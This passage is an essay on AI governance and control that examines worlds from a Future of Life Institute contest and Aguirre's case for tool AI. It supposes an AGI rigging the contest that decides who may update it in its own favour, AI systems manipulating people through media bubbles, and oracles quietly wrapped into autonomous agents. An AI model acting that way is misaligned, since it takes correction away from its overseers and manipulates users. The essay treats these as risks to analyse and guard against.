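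Yass concludes that human control and AI control should not really differ. If people give control to an AI that has their interests at heart, he says, it "hands the control right back". In the story, the AGI eventually dissolves into humanity. This works only if the AGI is aligned. Yass says people could not turn off a system this powerful or try again after a mistake, so they would have control only for as long as the AGI chose to give it to them.

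### Peace Through Prophecy: betting on laws

Peace Through Prophecy, which the Future of Life Institute credits to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, spreads decisions across many new institutions. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, has the change begin with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate local government. Some provinces let AI models set certain taxes, use AI to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. Other regions copy what works because they want the same economic growth.

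In a prediction market, people trade bets on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. If a bet that pays $1 when something happens costs 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. In Wagner's United States, Congress decides how to weight an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and gross domestic product, instead of passing laws directly. Traders then bet on how each proposed law would affect the index. If they expected the index to reach 104 with a law and 101 without it (these numbers are invented), the law would pass automatically, as long as it met a few basic conditions such as being easy to understand and respecting rights. Hanson proposed this system, called futarchy. LessWrong, a forum and wiki, gives his motto as "Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs".

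People keep more control over the goals here than in Core Central, since their representatives can change the index. But they give up more control over the laws, because a favourable forecast is enough to pass one, whereas somebody can reject an advisor's recommendation. Goodhart's law applies to the index too. If AI systems became the best traders, the prices would largely reflect their judgment, although traders who got things wrong would at least lose money.

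AI advice nearly causes a war in 2038. American and Chinese systems respond to ambiguous military moves by recommending a more aggressive posture, and each side's response triggers the other's system again. For about a day, both countries wrongly believe they are being invaded, until high-level talks end the crisis. Wagner attributes the near-war to fast interactions between automated systems rather than to misalignment. The episode shows that formal human decisions may provide little control when officials have no time to question the advice.

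Because of the crisis, the superpowers agree to merge their leading AI projects and work together on alignment. Wagner doesn't expect the real world to be so lucky. He thinks better government could help a great deal by 2070 but would come too late for 2030. A commenter on his post cites a critique of futarchy by Vaintrob, who concluded that the effective altruism community should not spend resources promoting it.

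In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson argues that people are less willing to hand over decisions when making them is a big part of their power and identity. That would seem to describe members of Congress. He also considers small, secretive organisations poor candidates, because too few people have the information needed to trade. Many military decisions would have the same problem, including the ones that nearly cause Wagner's war.

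### Leaving, and taking a turn

In Digital Nations, AI systems can lead political communities. "Digital persons" raised by humans also propose new ways to reduce inequality, which had barely improved before. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, the team hopes that digital persons could find a third option in moral conflicts that people prefer to both existing ones. Founders of nations recruit citizens through "persuasion", not "coercion". People can belong to several of these nations and leave them fairly easily, because membership doesn't depend on where they live. In Core Central, by contrast, anyone who moves abroad will find the same AI system advising their new government.

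AI for the People, the subject of the sixth episode, gives ordinary citizens a more direct role. The Future of Life Institute says that randomly selected committees serve as lawmakers and that people can sell their personal data for income. New members who have never written a law might depend on AI advice even more than career politicians do. Kamande, who runs a science education company in Kenya, worries that people who keep delegating their thinking to AI will become "zombies". She wants students to question every answer and ask whether it is the best they could get, a habit that would be just as useful on a lawmaking committee.

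## Crossing Points and Hall of Mirrors: narrow tools, with general AI kept apart

Core Central puts one AGI inside every government. Crossing Points and Hall of Mirrors, two of the third-prize worlds, keep AGI away from most people and leave everyday work to more limited systems. AGI is too expensive for ordinary people to use in Crossing Points and too dangerous to let out in Hall of Mirrors. Neither team could leave AGI out of its world, because the Future of Life Institute required it.

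### Oracles for governments, a tutor for everyone else

The AGIs in Crossing Points need enormous processing power, and a United Nations consortium regulates them. Riesen explains in the Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* that industry and governments are their main users. The United States and the EU have AGI "oracles" that help predict a policy's effects. People may watch AGIs debate philosophy on television, but one guest compares the public's knowledge of these systems to its knowledge of the state or the economy, which people deal with only in certain settings.

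Officials can ignore their oracle's forecast, but the public is in a weaker position. If a government defends a new tax by citing its oracle's forecast, citizens have no AGI of their own to check it with.

Ordinary people use simpler tools. The most popular is SkillJump, a tutor that learns about its users and suggests what they could study to reach their goals. Many jobs have disappeared and people receive a basic income, so they often learn for pleasure. Some go rock climbing in virtual reality, with feedback to their muscles, even if their bodies or surroundings would otherwise prevent it.

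SkillJump began as a system for training a company's employees. When the company failed, an activist collective took it over and turned it into what Riesen calls "a tool for the people". An employer would want the tutor to recommend skills that the business needs, while the collective can let it follow the learner's own plans, though the software might be equally capable either way. Users still depend on whoever runs it, and the collective could also start recommending what suits its own cause.

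### A health tool that can't follow its patient

One of the team's stories features an Indonesian grandfather whose very advanced AI health tool still doesn't understand his dialect. Hanschke, who is half Indonesian, contributed the story. The tool gives the grandfather less help than it gives people who speak the way its developers expected, but it doesn't manipulate him or make him dependent.

Czech, who researches technology for older adults, including people with dementia, says developers often think about accessibility only after they have built the product. Riesen asks whether AI could supply the foresight they lack. Hanschke finds this hard to imagine, because developers train AI on data about the world as it is. Some of the developers she works with ask whether they are "ethical now", but she doubts there is a point at which anyone can stop asking.

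Users sometimes find ways around a bad design. The guests mention research on players with visual impairments who use the hero's sword in the video game *The Legend of Zelda* like a cane, swinging it to feel out the space around them. The game happens to allow this, but a patient has far fewer ways to work around a health tool that misunderstands the symptoms and returns a confident recommendation.

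Hanschke therefore advises developers to ask whether AI is the right tool. She compares them to people with a hammer who see nails everywhere, and warns that AI may be a "band-aid" over a structural problem or may replace an easier fix. Czech says the communities she works with often need better transport or a policy change instead. The grandfather might be better off with a nurse who speaks his dialect, but he is unlikely to be offered one if a health service has already spent the money on the tool.

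The team also refuses to solve problems by altering human nature, unlike the neo-ascetics of Computing Counsel with their treatment, and would rather change people's surroundings. One guest says she finds the idea of changing her own will almost dystopian, and imagines switching off her altruism so that she could use people to make money.

This applies even to a sometimes violent anti-technology movement in the story, whose members call themselves "heavily unplugged men". The guests treat such groups as a sign that something isn't working, and accept them as a downside of free will. The movement has a valid concern about data. A monitoring system tracks how people obtain goods or use a passport, and migrants with no data in it face discrimination because nobody knows anything about them. The Crossing Points team wants to find out what causes a desire for independence and learn from it, whereas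 the Core Central team hoped to remove that desire from its AI.

### Who may update the AGI?

One AGI in Crossing Points decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes so as to reduce tension between countries. It foresees that countries will fight over control of it, so it creates a virtual war in which they compete for shares that give them a say in how to update it.

The idea came from Nicol Ogston, the team's civil servant, who was not in the interview. Czech thinks it resembles sports betting, with people backing a country and so giving it virtual assets to fight with. Riesen suggests it is like the board game Risk. The purpose is to give human aggression a harmless outlet with real stakes, as the Olympics were supposed to do.

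The countries are right to compete over updates to the AGI, because whoever can update it influences all its later decisions, whereas approving the location of one stockpile settles only that decision. But skill at a war game is a strange qualification for updating an AGI, and a country that loses might go back to real weapons. The AGI also designed the contest that decides who may change it. If it were faulty, it could choose rules that favour players who wouldn't fix the fault.

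### Siren and the media bubbles

The only AGI in Hall of Mirrors is Siren, which belongs to Google's AI company, DeepMind. It has written music and some books on carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens the people who come into contact with it and monitors them afterwards, even if they only hear its music. Vassar says in the Future of Life Institute's *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?* that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

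Narrow AI, in Vassar's broad sense, is everywhere else. It is superhuman at many small tasks and nearly as good as well-regarded experts at most of what society measures and grades. The best doctors are still humans who rely heavily on AI, but a purely artificial doctor may be as good as a president's doctor today. Vassar guesses that good AI therapists, perhaps with better medicine, cut office workers' deaths from overdoses and similar causes to a third or a quarter of today's rate. Most children learn at least four or five times faster, thanks to better teaching and possibly drugs.

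The systems that teach these children also draw them into closed media bubbles. A child who gets little attention from their parents can get endless attention from commercial and open-source products. The products a child encounters first build feedback loops that "almost entirely" determine the person's later decisions. Parents who know the technology and what they want can choose their children's bubble, which will then hardly change.

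In the largest bubble, which is Chinese, machines monitor everything people do and coach them in showing gratitude to their parents. Vassar thinks the second-largest group might be the people, probably hundreds of millions, who are trapped in pornographic worlds and "effectively mind-controlled by AI". Like the personalised art in Computing Counsel, these worlds are hard to leave because they suit their users so well.

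Riesen wonders why AI doesn't help people agree on facts and goals, when the entry says it can show groups whether their behaviour fits their aims. Vassar answers that AI helps enormously to establish whatever goals its designers want, if those goals are psychologically plausible. Mostly the designers want people to consume products. In China, where he imagines more widely shared values, the goals include longer lives and a sustainable environment. Even an exploitative bubble has reason to keep its residents mentally healthy, so that the residents can keep collecting government benefits. Good health and calm are therefore poor evidence that people in this world control their own lives.

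None of the AI in these bubbles could make even a small contribution to physics, but a product can shape a child's tastes without that ability. It only has to reach the child early, learn what holds their attention and keep supplying it. Limiting an AI's abilities may stop it from taking over the world, but does not by itself protect its users' agency, which also depends on what its designers want and whether users can find that out and leave.

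Vassar thinks the language models of 2023 could already have helped people to resist. He would train them to notice the emotional dynamics of a situation and to challenge nonsense, because people need social support when everyone around them is going along with it. Such a model wouldn't have to be more capable than those that maintain the bubbles, but its developer would need a financial or other reason to want users to disagree with the people around them.

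### Why Siren stays in quarantine

Vassar believes an optimistic future with AGI requires strictly isolating the AGI, unless people can make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in 20 years. He calls that "laughable", though AI and other ways of improving human thinking might make such progress possible within the century. Choosing an AGI's goals would presumably be a large part of that work.

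He gives his imagined society a 70% chance of early collapse, but says the figure may be above 80%. If the society survived until 2045, he would expect it to last quite a long time, except for the danger from Siren. Isolation only delays that danger, and people would eventually need a more permanent solution.

The quarantine works partly because the public mistakes narrow AI for general intelligence, so hardly anyone outside DeepMind funds or pursues AGI. Vassar says the mind control contributes to this confusion. The confusion may help keep everyone alive, but it also prevents people from deciding what should happen to Siren, because they can't tell it from a chatbot.

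### The forecasts in 2026

The Crossing Points team expected cost to keep AGI rare. One guest points out that AI data centres use a lot of energy and that ChatGPT, though nowhere close to AGI, had apparently cost $100 million to train. But a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over any number of users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Spread over 1 billion users, $100 million is ten cents each, and even a model that cost a hundred times as much would be $10 each. Each answer also costs money to produce, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI is cutting its prices to win more customers.

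A system that matched humans at every task might still be scarce at first, and governments could keep it scarce by law, but cost alone no longer looks like a good reason to expect scarcity. The team's concern for people designers overlook doesn't depend on cost, and it becomes more pressing as assistants spread. A hospital tool that can't handle a dialect causes a local problem, but the same flaw in the most popular assistant puts all the dialect's speakers at a disadvantage.

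Vassar's forecast has held up less well. He made Siren the only AI in his world that could do important original mathematics. He compared OpenAI's technology to C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, and thought it might stay below human performance for a long time without drastic improvement. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

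He seems to have been wrong about what original mathematics requires, since a system can prove a famous conjecture without being better than humans at every task. That would leave his warning about AGI untested. It seems less likely that these models are AGI by his standard. If they are, he overestimated the danger, because AGI arrived outside any quarantine like Siren's and the world did not end almost immediately. Anyone who planned to start the quarantine when AI began to do important mathematics would already be too late, or would have to choose another sign.

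His argument about philosophy still holds. If AI advances faster than he expected, people have even less time to work out what to do with it.

The argument about bubbles doesn't depend on where the line between narrow and general AI falls. There is little sign so far of mind control on the scale he imagines. Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rare in the conversations with Claude they examined, although a general assistant may differ from a product built to hold people's attention. His point about designers' goals has better support. OpenAI reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within 200 days of the adverts' launch and helps pay for free access. In Computing Counsel, AI advisors end advertising, whereas OpenAI sells it in ChatGPT. OpenAI is thus earning money from something users may not want, though this doesn't mean that adverts change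 ChatGPT's answers.

### The case for tools at the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre, who helped run the contest, later argued that governments should stop anyone from building AGI, at least until people know how to do it safely. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts. He would allow AI that lacks this combination, which he calls Tool AI. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is extremely capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous.

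Tool AI is therefore a wider category than narrow AI. It can include a general assistant of roughly human ability, or even a smart and general oracle that only answers questions, if people have guaranteed control over it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, explains that this control requires people to be closely involved and to make the key decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number. Aguirre hopes that some properties can be proved mathematically, such as that a person can always shut the system down. AI that proves difficult theorems makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, but somebody still has to define the property exactly before a machine can prove it.

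He argues that tools would provide most of what people want from AGI. Medical researchers with powerful tools could speed up the search for cures, though he accepts that some cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He favors delay because people can still build AGI later and may not get a second chance if they rush. To enforce the delay, he proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers who combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care, while makers of more limited systems would be partly protected from this liability.

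Aguirre shares much of Vassar's worry about tools. He expects tech companies to persuade customers through AI assistants instead of search engines and feeds, and he expects content that is compulsive for one particular person. Controlling the AI wouldn't prevent this, since the companies in Hall of Mirrors may already control their products perfectly. He proposes an assistant with a fiduciary duty to its user, the idea that came out of the 2019 summit.

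He writes that tools are probably manageable, at least as long as they stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of March 2025. The models that settled mathematical conjectures in 2026 are well beyond those systems, so his reassurance doesn't extend to them.

A year after the essay, a coalition of unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives adopted 33 principles. Hardin (2026) announced them for FLI in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" over systems that replace people. It demands that humans have both the authority and the capacity to understand and override AI, whereas officials in the near-war of Peace Through Prophecy had the authority but lacked the capacity.

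The declaration asks for less than Aguirre wants. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it. It would not prohibit AGI as such, but highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it was obvious that people could control them. It is more detailed about users, stating that AI should not enfeeble them or addict them through flattery. AI that does the work of a doctor or lawyer would have to meet the same duties to the client. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

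*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that in its poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 80% preferred human control with strong limits and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. These questions are little help in judging what people think of useful tools. Another question asked voters to choose between protecting families from AI designed to create dependency and allowing AI tutors, coaches and companions "without strict limits". Someone who wanted a tutor like SkillJump with sensible rules would probably have chosen protection, as 73% did.

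### Can a tool stay a tool?

A serious objection to Aguirre's plan is that capable tools turn into agents too easily. He concedes in a footnote that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that can't easily be made autonomous. If an oracle recommends the next step in a project, a short program could carry it out, send the result back to the oracle and prompt it for another. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this whenever waiting for a person's approval was the slowest part of the work.

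Aguirre suggests training systems that are weak at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. This might work for an AI that predicts protein shapes, but it would ruin an AI advisor, whose job is to recommend actions.

Narrow tools also tend to become more general as people improve them. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that doing it safely requires extensive knowledge of the world. The grandfather's health tool would likewise serve him better if it could handle more dialects and had more information about how he lives. Such improvements would be welcome, and there would be no obvious point at which to stop making them.

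This is why Aguirre relies on legal limits as well as good design. A limit on computing power applies to a system whether its makers call it a tool or an agent. But he acknowledges that better data and algorithms can reduce the computing power a given ability requires. A fixed limit would then allow more capable systems every year, so governments would have to keep lowering it while companies and users asked for better tools.
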